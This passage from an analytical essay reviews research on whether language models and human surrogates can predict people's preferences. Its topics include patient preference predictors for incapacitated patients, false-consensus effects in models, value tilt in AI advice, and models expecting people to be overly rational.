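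The Deep Value Benchmark, a 2025 test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, measures whether models attribute a user's choices to her values or to surface features. The model first sees choices in which the two always occur together. For example, the user might always prefer a frank answer in formal language to a tactful one in casual language. The test then separates the two, and the model must predict whether she would prefer a frank, casual answer or a tactful, formal one. On average, models followed the underlying value only 30 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

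This shows a strong tendency to generalize from style, but it doesn't prove the models were wrong about any particular user. Her earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, and she may care more about formality. The benchmark assumes the value matters more, which is often reasonable for moral principles but less so for restaurants. The safest conclusion is that a model that has predicted a user's choices perfectly so far may still be wrong about why she made them, and that the mistake will appear only when her circumstances change.

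A model can make incompatible predictions from a single description of a user. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. For example, a model might estimate that a user would pay up to $180 for one hotel and $220 for another, which implies that the second is worth $40 more to her. But when asked directly how much more the second hotel could cost before she stopped preferring it, the model might answer $90.

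Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind that persisted after averaging over repeated answers. The two answers can't both be right if, as they assume, a hotel's value to the user is a fixed sum of money, but their test doesn't show which answer is closer to what she would pay. If the second hotel costs $60 more than the first, an assistant would book the cheaper hotel if it used the first method and the more expensive one if it used the second.

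## Can a model predict a patient's wishes better than the family?

In hospitals, families sometimes have to guess whether a patient would want to be kept alive. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. An ambulance crew revives her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

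When a patient can't make her own treatment decisions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a spouse or close relative. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen if she could still decide. The main alternative is the best interests standard, under which the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient's overall well-being. An advance directive, in which people record their treatment wishes while they still can, would often make it unnecessary to guess what a patient would want, but most people never write one. Medicine is the clearest test of preference prediction because families have to make this kind of guess and researchers have measured how often they get it right.

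### How well families do

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate guessed correctly, researchers ask people who can still make decisions what they would want in a hypothetical scenario, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* quotes one such scenario, in which a major stroke has left you in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

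*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy either.

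In Eyal and colleagues' experiment on couples, by contrast, only asking clearly improved accuracy. But those couples asked about the same statements they were then tested on, and they improved only on those. A husband who once said he wouldn't want to "end up on machines" hasn't told his wife whether he would accept a ventilator for a week with a fair chance of recovery. Some smaller studies did find a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team. The content of the conversation probably matters more than whether one took place.

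Whether 68 percent is good depends on how far opinion is split. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, provide the figures needed to check this for 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, whose partners had answered the same questionnaire. Three of the questions concerned medical treatment:

| Treatment | Most common preference | Share who held it | Partners who predicted wrongly |
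|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation if the heart or breathing stops | Wants it | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery of capacity is unlikely | Would forgo them | 94.6% | 8.4% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Would accept it | 59.1% | 30.4% |

Partners could also answer that they had no idea. Averaged over the three questions, the paper's figures imply that partners were right about 63 percent of the time, wrong 22 percent of the time and had no idea 15 percent of the time. A predictor that gave everyone the most common answer would have been right 72 percent of the time. Partners who gave an answer did only slightly better, at about 74 percent, and on life-prolonging measures they did worse than the predictor.

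Yet about 82 percent of partners felt they knew the other person's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt they knew these wishes very well were more accurate, getting about half a question more right out of three than those who felt they knew them poorly.

Meier and colleagues also note that surrogates in earlier research frequently projected their own preferences onto the patient. How much this hurts depends on the question. Suppose that couples were no more alike than strangers. Someone who assumed that their partner shared their own wish about resuscitation would be right whenever both wanted it or both refused it, which is

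0.633² + 0.367² ≈ 0.54,

or 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the most common answer. On life-prolonging measures, where nearly everyone agrees, the same assumption would be right 90 percent of the time. Real couples are probably more alike than strangers, which would make projection somewhat safer. It remains a poor strategy for people whose own wishes are unusual.

Surrogates' errors may also be systematic. Meier and colleagues cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted. They add that surrogates may still predict patients' wishes better than physicians do.

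### Predictors built on other people's answers

If the most common answer predicts a patient's wishes about as well as a spouse does, a statistical model that adjusts it for age or religion might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007 and says the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use a large survey of what treatment people would want in various scenarios, along with their age, gender, education, religion, health and general attitudes. For an incapacitated patient, the model would estimate the probability that someone with her characteristics would want a given treatment.

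Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first working preference predictor based on machine learning. They used data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of the same survey that Meier and colleagues drew on, and predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation. They compared three models. The first used only demographic data, the second used data that hospital records would probably contain, and the third also used richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The highest accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

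The best model was only modestly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 65.2 percent of 1,469 older adults from the same survey wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everybody would therefore have been right about 65 percent of the time, roughly five points below the best model.

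The models' lead over the partners depends on how we count partners who said they had no idea. Meier and colleagues' figures suggest that about a sixth of partners gave that answer about resuscitation, if it was about as common there as on the question about reduced awareness. In that case, about 56 percent of all partners were right, and the best model was about 15 points ahead. Among partners who made a prediction, 67 percent were right, and the model's lead falls to three or four points. A predictor that always gives an answer is useful to a family with no idea what to do, but it may not be much more accurate than a partner who is fairly sure.

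The answers are also unreliable, partly because few respondents knew how often resuscitation works. Only 9.3 percent of the 1,469 older adults knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital and later go home. People who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers could predict perfectly what people say and still recommend a treatment that some of them would refuse if they knew how rarely it works.

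### Predictors that learn from one patient's answers

One approach is to have a language model infer a patient's priorities from a few of her earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In each question, patients chose between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given a patient's answers to 28 questions, GPT-4 predicted her answers to 20 others with about 70 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 53 percent with only five sample answers, barely better than chance, and 64 percent with ten. Further examples added little.

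The 50 patients in this experiment were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated their answers from those of real people with a history of cancer, so the result shows how well GPT-4 can recover a pattern produced by a statistical procedure. Real patients' answers may be less regular, or may follow rules that the procedure misses.

The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used 605 synthetic patients with different priorities, who chose between donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice with 75.5 percent accuracy when given one earlier choice, and 80.0 percent when given five. Since one example worked nearly as well as five, much of this accuracy probably came from preferences almost everyone shares, such as wanting more years with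 a working kidney. With five examples, GPT-4's average stated confidence was about 79 percent, close to its actual accuracy. This is a good sign for calibration, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones.

The digital twins in the previous section did poorly mainly because the information about each person had little to do with the questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of people's moral judgments about which patient should receive a kidney, found a different problem. Language models given 20 of a person's own decisions predicted the next ones little or no better than models given none. The examples contained enough information about the person, since a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82 percent accuracy, but the language models failed to use it. For a patient who has answered a structured questionnaire,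 a conventional statistical model may be a better choice than a language model.

Even an accurate prediction helps only if surrogates act on it. A wife who already feels sure of the answer has little reason to accept a computer's prediction, and the students in Krueger and Clement's study gave other people's choices too little weight even after learning of 20 of them. But some resistance would be sensible, because a family that has never seen a predictor succeed has no reason to trust it. Showing them how well it had predicted the same patient's other answers would give them a reason to.

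Some surrogates also have aims other than predicting what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient. Some of those interviewed feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. For a surrogate who thinks this way, a better prediction is only one consideration, and scoring her decision as a failed prediction misdescribes what she was doing.

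A project at the National University of Singapore avoids part of this problem by involving patients before they lose capacity. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns from scenarios how someone weighs a longer life against comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests treatments and shows which values led to each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time. That figure would be weaker evidence than a correct blind prediction if participants saw the suggestion before giving their own view, because Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people readily defend choices they didn't make.

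### Is an accurate prediction enough?

Even a very accurate population-based predictor faces an ethical objection. It might recommend withdrawing S's feeding tube because most married women in their twenties would want that, even though the calculation left out her own reasons and values. Brian Earp and his co-authors proposed the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4) to meet this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material such as the patient's emails, health records, interviews and questionnaires.

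Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics of this proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, so they base their case for its accuracy on Starke and colleagues' model and Park and colleagues' interview study. They argue that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates achieve.

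That comparison mixes two scales. The 85 percent is relative to people's own consistency, while the model's actual accuracy was 69 percent, almost the same as the surrogates' 68. The survey questions often had more than two possible answers, so 69 percent is more impressive than it would be on yes-or-no questions, but it is little evidence about whether a model would predict better than a patient's husband. Marchegiani (2026), who opposes the proposal, makes the same mistake in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* by saying that the model inferred preferences correctly 84 percent of the time, and argues that a fine-tuned model would do worse.

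Annoni's objection applies however accurate the prediction is. *It is not about autonomy* (2025) challenges the assumption that substituted judgment respects the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide. As Marchegiani summarises the argument, autonomy involves taking part in a decision as well as getting the outcome one would have chosen. If a friend orders the meal you would have picked, you get what you wanted without having chosen it.

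Earp and colleagues (2025) accepted that the process matters but replied that a personalised predictor draws on what the patient herself said and did, which connects its output to her in a way that demographic statistics can't. Annoni was not persuaded, because in his view respecting her autonomy requires a preference that she expressed through a specific act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. Telling a friend that life on a ventilator sounds awful reveals an attitude, and people have many attitudes they would set aside when making a real decision.

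Annoni seems right that predicting a patient's choice differs from letting the patient make it, but this is also true when a husband does the predicting. If neither prediction is an exercise of the patient's autonomy, the objection gives no reason to prefer the less accurate one. It does weaken the claim that a predictor deserves special authority because it speaks for the patient. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Annoni treats relieving surrogates' distress as a separate reason to develop such tools, and asks what else could justify them.

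Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025) suggest a living will that a predictor helps to write, which would turn the prediction into a real decision. While the patient can still decide, the predictor drafts answers for situations she hasn't considered, and she corrects and approves them. This meets most of Annoni's objection, because what she signs is her own act. It would also let her catch the predictor's mistakes, which only she can recognise. However, she has to take part in advance, which most people fail to do. Earp and colleagues hope that a draft would make this easier, but it can't help someone like S, who never expected to need one.

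Marchegiani's own argument is a dilemma. If the patient's messages and records contain clear evidence of what she would want, the family should read it directly, and the predictor is unnecessary. If they don't, the model can only rely on patterns it learned from other people, while giving the impression that it knows this patient.

Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and for years she repeated this teaching to her family and online. She recently told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but hid this from her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on everything she wrote would probably reproduce the view she stated most often. A friend who knew the whole story might give her recent doubts more weight.

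Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool. It would search Alice's messages for relevant passages and show them word for word, with the date and recipient, sorted by whether they support or oppose treatment. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. This makes it much easier to catch a joke or an outdated opinion. It also exposes more of Alice's private life, since a relative looking for her views on ventilators might come across evidence of an affair.

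However, the dilemma leaves out evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. Alice may never have mentioned life support but may often have written about dreading dependence, refusing help after an operation and admiring an uncle who stopped his chemotherapy. Together, these make it more likely that she would refuse it, though they don't settle the question. Park and colleagues' participants gave such indirect clues far more often than they stated an answer. A search tool could find the clues, but someone would still have to combine them.

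There is some reason to doubt both families and language models. In Shalowitz and colleagues' review, prior discussion didn't improve families' predictions, and in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, language models failed to learn from 20 relevant examples. Families and models could also work together. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites an email in which a patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. If a program checked that the email existed and showed it in full, the family could judge both the email and what the predictor inferred from it.

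Some critics also argue that a predictor would have to be clearly more accurate than surrogates to justify the cost, the loss of privacy and the risk that families defer to a number. Earp and colleagues reply that equal accuracy would help patients who have no surrogate, and might relieve relatives of some of the strain of deciding alone. Both points seem sound, because they concern different uses. When a patient has nobody to speak for her, there may be no other information about her wishes, but overruling a daughter who says she knows what her father wanted requires much stronger evidence.

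All the hit rates in this section count a prediction as correct if it matches the patient's stated choice. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic that a predictor should instead identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a man with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused a drip, although the medicine in it would give him the life he wants. Recommending the drip would count as an error on all these tests, whether the recommendation came from a predictor or from a relative who understood what he valued beyond avoiding needles.

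## Do AI models project their own views onto other people?

People asked to predict their spouse's medical treatment wishes often give their own instead. A language model doesn't need medical treatment, but it can still have something like a view of its own to project. Suppose an assistant overestimates how many of a user's colleagues would prefer a quiet restaurant. It may be projecting the answer it usually gives when asked which it would choose, a preference the prompt assigned it (for instance, by telling it to play someone who likes quiet), or a general preference for calm and comfort that it learned in training.

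These explanations can be tested in different ways. If the default answer is the cause, the model should overestimate how popular its own choice is across many unrelated questions. If an assigned choice is the cause, assigning the opposite choice should change the estimate. If trained values are the cause, the errors should lean towards the model's values and be largest for groups that don't share them. If Dawes's argument holds, none of these should much affect a model that has learned from so many people.

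### The 1977 stories, with the choice already made

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2025) tested assigned choices using four stories from Ross and colleagues (1977), about a term paper, a supermarket commercial, a speeding ticket and the space programme. Four models from 2023 and 2024 each role-played 40 undergraduates, who differed only in name, gender and whether they were Korean or European American.

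The original experiment compared students who had made different choices, but the models' characters rarely disagreed. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters picked the same option. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote a choice into the conversation, as though the model had already given it, and asked what percentage of its peers would choose each option. They did this with both choices for every character. When Claude 3 Opus had supposedly agreed to sign the supermarket's release, it estimated that 61.0 percent of its peers would sign. When it had supposedly refused, it estimated 35.5 percent. GPT-4's estimates of how many peers would write the term paper alone were almost the same under both choices, at 60.0 and 59.7 percent.

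The table shows the gap between the two estimates in percentage points, next to the gap among the original students:

| Story | Students, 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket commercial | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
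| Average | 17.2 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

(Choi and colleagues list the students' gap on the space programme as 17.2, but that is the average for all four stories.)

Assigned choices clearly affected many of the estimates, but not consistently. Mixtral's gap was more than twice the students' on the supermarket story and close to zero on the term paper. Choi and colleagues found statistically significant gaps in 12 of the 16 combinations, including LLaMA 2's gap of only one point. Statistical significance means less here than it would with people, because the 40 characters are one model answering under 40 names, with its randomness set to the minimum.

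Some of the gaps seem to come from a stock answer. On the term paper, Claude 3 Opus estimated for every character that 60 percent of students would make the same choice it had supposedly made, whichever that was. GPT-4 did the same on the space programme. This answer produces a 20-point gap on any question, regardless of what students prefer.

Playing a student could also explain part of the effect. Real students project, so a model that plays one convincingly should show a gap even if its own estimates don't depend on its choice. The results for Korean and American characters give this some support. In a 2019 study by Choi and Cha, the gap on the supermarket story was 39 points among Korean students and 9 among Americans. GPT-4's gap was also larger for its Korean characters (15.5 points against 1.0), as was Claude 3 Opus's (31 against 20). But on the space programme, Claude 3 Opus had a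 gap of 1 point for Koreans and 17 for Americans, and Mixtral showed no reliable difference on any story. The experiment can't separate a model's own estimate from its portrayal of a student's, because the question was about "your peers".

### How easily the gap changes

In a second study, Choi and colleagues added a paragraph to the conversation before asking for the estimate, or asked the model to reason about it. On the supermarket story, the gaps came out like this:

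| What came before the estimate | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assigned choice | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Reasons for that choice | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasons for the other choice | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| An irrelevant paragraph | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 |
| Reasoning, then revising it | 24.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 46.6 |

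A negative gap means that the model predicted that fewer people would sign when it had supposedly agreed to sign than when it had refused. Adding reasons for the other choice reversed the gap in all four models. These reasons were in the first person, as if the model had given them. For example, after supposedly agreeing to sign, GPT-4 supposedly explained that it had chosen not to sign because nobody had asked its consent before filming. Its estimates followed the explanation instead of the earlier choice. The reversal looks more like consistency with the latest statement in the conversation than a more balanced view of other people.

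The irrelevant paragraph, which described unicorns riding a rainbow to an ice cream party, raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37 and more than doubled GPT-4's. It shouldn't have changed a settled belief about what students would do in a supermarket, so these numbers probably depend heavily on the form of the conversation.

Choi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect. It did for Claude 3 Opus on the supermarket story, but when GPT-4 reasoned and then revised its reasoning, its gap nearly tripled. On the term paper, the same procedure changed Claude 3 Opus's gap from 20 to −40 points, an error twice as large in the opposite direction, so it expected people to favour whichever option it had supposedly rejected. An assistant that has just recommended a restaurant can't rely on further reasoning to keep its recommendation from influencing its guess about what the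 other guests would prefer. It would be safer to make the guess in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the recommendation.

### Default answers

Assigning a model a choice shows how it estimates other people's choices after being given one, but not whether it projects its own usual choice. The published figures allow a rough check. The model had a usual choice in 15 of the 16 combinations (LLaMA 2 split evenly on the speeding ticket). For the runs in which the assigned choice matched the usual one, we can compare the model's estimate of the share of peers who would agree with the share of students who made that choice in 1977.

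The models clearly overestimated agreement in only two cases. Mixtral never signed the release and expected 64 percent of its peers to refuse, but 34 percent of the students had refused. Claude 3 Opus usually voted to cut back the space programme and expected 60 percent to do the same, but 40 percent had. Two estimates were almost exact and the other eleven were too low. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral chose to contest the speeding ticket every time, yet each expected most students to pay it.

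This check is crude because students may choose differently now, and because estimates that stay near 60 percent will always understate a large majority. But it gives no sign that these models generally overestimated how many people would make the same choices they did.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) ran a much larger study, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. Most models almost always gave the same answer to both questions, and on average the two answers differed about 10 percent of the time.

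A model that expects others to share its opinion could be projecting, but its "own" opinion could also simply repeat what most people say. On many statements, its opinion and its prediction may both be right. Nearly everyone agrees that accountants are good at mathematics, so a model that agrees and expects others to agree has made no mistake.

The cases where the answers differ are more informative, and many of them involve aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 raters did. Models can therefore hold one view and attribute another to the majority, as they also did with the speeding ticket.

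### A famous experiment

A model might produce a gap because it recognizes the 1977 experiment, just as digital twins seem to have reproduced a famous finding about organ donation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this possibility with five other classic effects. The prompts varied in whether they named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook material or an invented equivalent.

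One of the five was Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants judge the length of lines after several other people have given the same wrong answer. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83.3 percent of the time with the textbook task and 39.2 percent with the invented one. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

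Choi and colleagues used the original stories but didn't name the experiment. In Bose's study, textbook material without the name produced no conformity, which is some evidence that recognition doesn't explain the gaps Choi and colleagues found either. But effects differ in whether naming the experiment matters. It made no difference to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences a later estimate. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates when the model could recall the relevant fact, but it determined them almost completely when the quantity was invented. Projection might work similarly, with a model relying on its own choice mainly when it has little information about the people in question. If so, tests on familiar American students would understate the problem for less familiar groups.

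The closest evidence on newer models comes from *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which reran 12 classic experiments, including the 1977 false consensus study. It tested ten models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and let them make their own choices. Its main score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the models' data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The score averaged 0.397 over all 12 experiments and 0.384 over the four on individual judgment, which include the false consensus study. Liu and colleagues don't report a separate result for that study, so it is unclear whether these models showed the false consensus effect.

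A low score on that experiment would also be hard to interpret. HumanStudy-Bench tests whether models can stand in for human participants, so a model loses points if it fails to show a human bias. But lacking that bias could help an assistant estimate what people want. A low score might also mean that the model made the same choice every time, as the older ones usually did, which would leave no second group to compare.

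Liu and colleagues also used two of the other experiments to check whether recognizing a study helps a model reproduce it. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source every time and gpt-oss-120B only 5 percent of the time, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In the other, both models usually recognized the study but failed to reproduce it. Rewording the materials changed the average scores by at most about five percentage points. Recognition evidently isn't enough to make a model behave like the original participants, though neither check included the false consensus study.

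### Values in advice

Models' trained values are easiest to see in their advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage, duty to ageing parents and disagreement with a manager. Users appeared to come from ten countries because they wrote in the local language, named their country, or both. Two other AI models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each rating a score for the country's own attitudes, taken from the World Values Survey.

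On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The difference was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85, while in Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey scores. By topic, the difference was largest for a woman's career after marriage and for arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey scores.

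Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal in Japan to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. A simpler possible explanation is that the models gave users from Nigeria and Japan about equally individualist advice. Adding the differences back to the survey scores puts the advice for both countries between 3.6 and 3.9, which is far above Nigeria's survey score and somewhat below Japan's. Nationality still made some difference, though, since the advice for India works out at about 3.

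The size of these differences also depends on how the audit scaled the survey answers. On attitudes to divorce, Nigeria scores 1.00, the lowest score, and Japan 5.00, the highest. Those scores would mean that every Nigerian respondent gave the most disapproving answer and every Japanese respondent the most accepting one, so the scaling has probably stretched the differences between countries. That would exaggerate both the Nigerian gap and the Japanese reversal. Because the 0.76 rests on only ten dilemmas and on AI judges that may share the models' leanings, it is better evidence of a tilt than of its exact size.

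Even a large tilt wouldn't show that a model projects its views onto other people, because advice isn't an estimate of what they want. A model could correctly predict that most Nigerians disapprove of divorce and still tell an unhappy wife that she may leave. The users in these dilemmas also aren't typical of their countries. The woman whose husband expects her to stop working says, "I do not want to give up my career." Advising her to keep it might come from a model's own values, but she also said she wanted to. Predicting her preference from the national average would be a worse mistake. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit doesn't measure what real users from these countries want.

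*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default in three models that chose between the options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. The models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, and about 92.5 percent of their choices stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed. The models therefore have fairly stable values that they could project, but the researchers didn't ask them to estimate other people's choices either. The ideological tilt of digital twins is more relevant evidence of projection, since those models were predicting real people's answers.

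This kind of bias can still cause trouble. Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a message to her brother about who should care for their father. If the assistant assumes that the brother puts his career first because it would recommend doing so, the message may offend him. The audit is a reason to check for such assumptions, but we can't infer from it how often assistants make them.

### A test that would settle the matter

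To test for projection, researchers would need to change a model's own view while keeping everything else it knows the same. They could start by writing several hundred new questions, each with two options, and surveying a population whose answers the model can't have seen in training. The model would answer each question itself, many times and in different wordings. In separate conversations, and without playing a role, it would estimate what share of that population chose each option. If it projects its default answers, it should overestimate how many people chose the options it favours. Krueger and Clement measured this "truly false" consensus effect in students.

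The same unrepresentative text might instead have caused this pattern by shaping both the model's preferences and its estimates. To rule this out, the researchers could train two copies of the model to have opposite preferences on each question, using examples that don't mention other people's preferences. Suppose 40 percent of the population would rather receive parcels in the evening than in the morning. If the copy that prefers evenings estimates 48 percent and the other estimates 36, their opposite preferences have produced a gap of 12 points.

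The copies might treat even these examples as evidence about the public. To check, a second pair of copies could learn the same preferences as facts about one stranger. If the stranger's preferences produced the same 12-point gap, the model would be giving too much weight to any opinion it had seen often in training. If they produced a gap of only 3 points, the model would be giving special weight to its own view, as Krueger and Clement's students did. A simpler test could use prompts instead of training, comparing "you chose evenings" with "one resident chose evenings".

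The survey should include groups whose values differ sharply from the model's defaults. The researchers should ask the model for advice as well as estimates, because a model can lean towards certain values without projecting them onto other people. For example, it might advise an unhappy wife in Lagos to leave her husband and still estimate correctly how many of her neighbours would disapprove.

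## Do AI models repeat people's mistaken beliefs about one another?

A model can misjudge a user's neighbours without projecting anything onto them, because it may have learned about them from people who were wrong. Suppose an employee at the firm with the late dinners writes to her sister that she would rather be home by nine but that everyone else loves staying late. The first claim is evidence of what she wants, but the second is evidence only of what she believes about her colleagues. A language model learns from both, and nothing in the text indicates that the second is false.

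Pluralistic ignorance makes this worse, because people who think their view is unpopular tend to keep quiet about it. Powdthavee and Geiger describe such a spiral for climate change, in which people who underestimate public support become less likely to voice their own. The text that reaches a model may then contain many claims that nobody cares and few statements from people who do.

Editing could also mislead a model. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out that editing removes mistakes and logical fallacies from books, blog posts and news articles. A model trained on the edited text may predict that people think more clearly than they do. Developers could easily miss this error because people also expect one another to be rational, so an overly rational imitation of a person seems lifelike.

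### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Liu and colleagues tested this with gambles. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average (its expected value), so a person who cared only about average winnings would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5. The researchers took 9,831 problems of this kind from an existing dataset, in which at least 15 people had answered each problem, and asked five models to predict what a participant would choose. Two of the models did as follows:

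| Source of the choices | Correlation with the option worth more on average | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering immediately | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Reasoning before answering made GPT-4 Turbo's predictions far more rational but hardly more accurate. When they reasoned first, the other three models, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, also predicted more rational choices than people made.

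Part of this difference comes from the form of the answer. With reasoning, each model gave a single prediction per problem. If 60 percent of people choose the option worth more, the best single prediction is that option, so a model that always made the best prediction would look more rational than the people themselves. But when Liu and colleagues asked what proportion of people would choose each option, which allowed a model to answer 60 percent, the correlations with expected value fell only slightly. They also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

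People seem to err in the same direction. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people who avoided risk expected others to avoid it too, but less strongly, and people who sought risk expected others to seek it less. But nobody has collected people's predictions for the 9,831 problems, so we can't tell whether the models' error is larger or smaller than people's.

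A second test had the models infer preferences from choices. If someone takes one orange sweet instead of a bag containing a red one and a green one, she probably likes orange a lot, but we learn almost nothing if the orange sweet was the only option. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Liu and colleagues had the models compare the same choices in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's.

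That could simply mean that GPT-4o and people both reasoned well, since the ranking from a formula that assumes rational choosers correlated 0.98 with people's. A harder version of the task replaced sweets with electric shocks. It is more informative because people's rankings departed further from the formula's. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with the formula's, so it seems to have shared some of people's departures from the formula.

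Nobody knows what the choosers in this task preferred, so the result shows a shared way of interpreting choices rather than a shared mistake. But a shared interpretation could easily become a shared mistake. For example, the friends and assistant of the user who keeps booking and cancelling gym classes may agree about what she wants and still be wrong.

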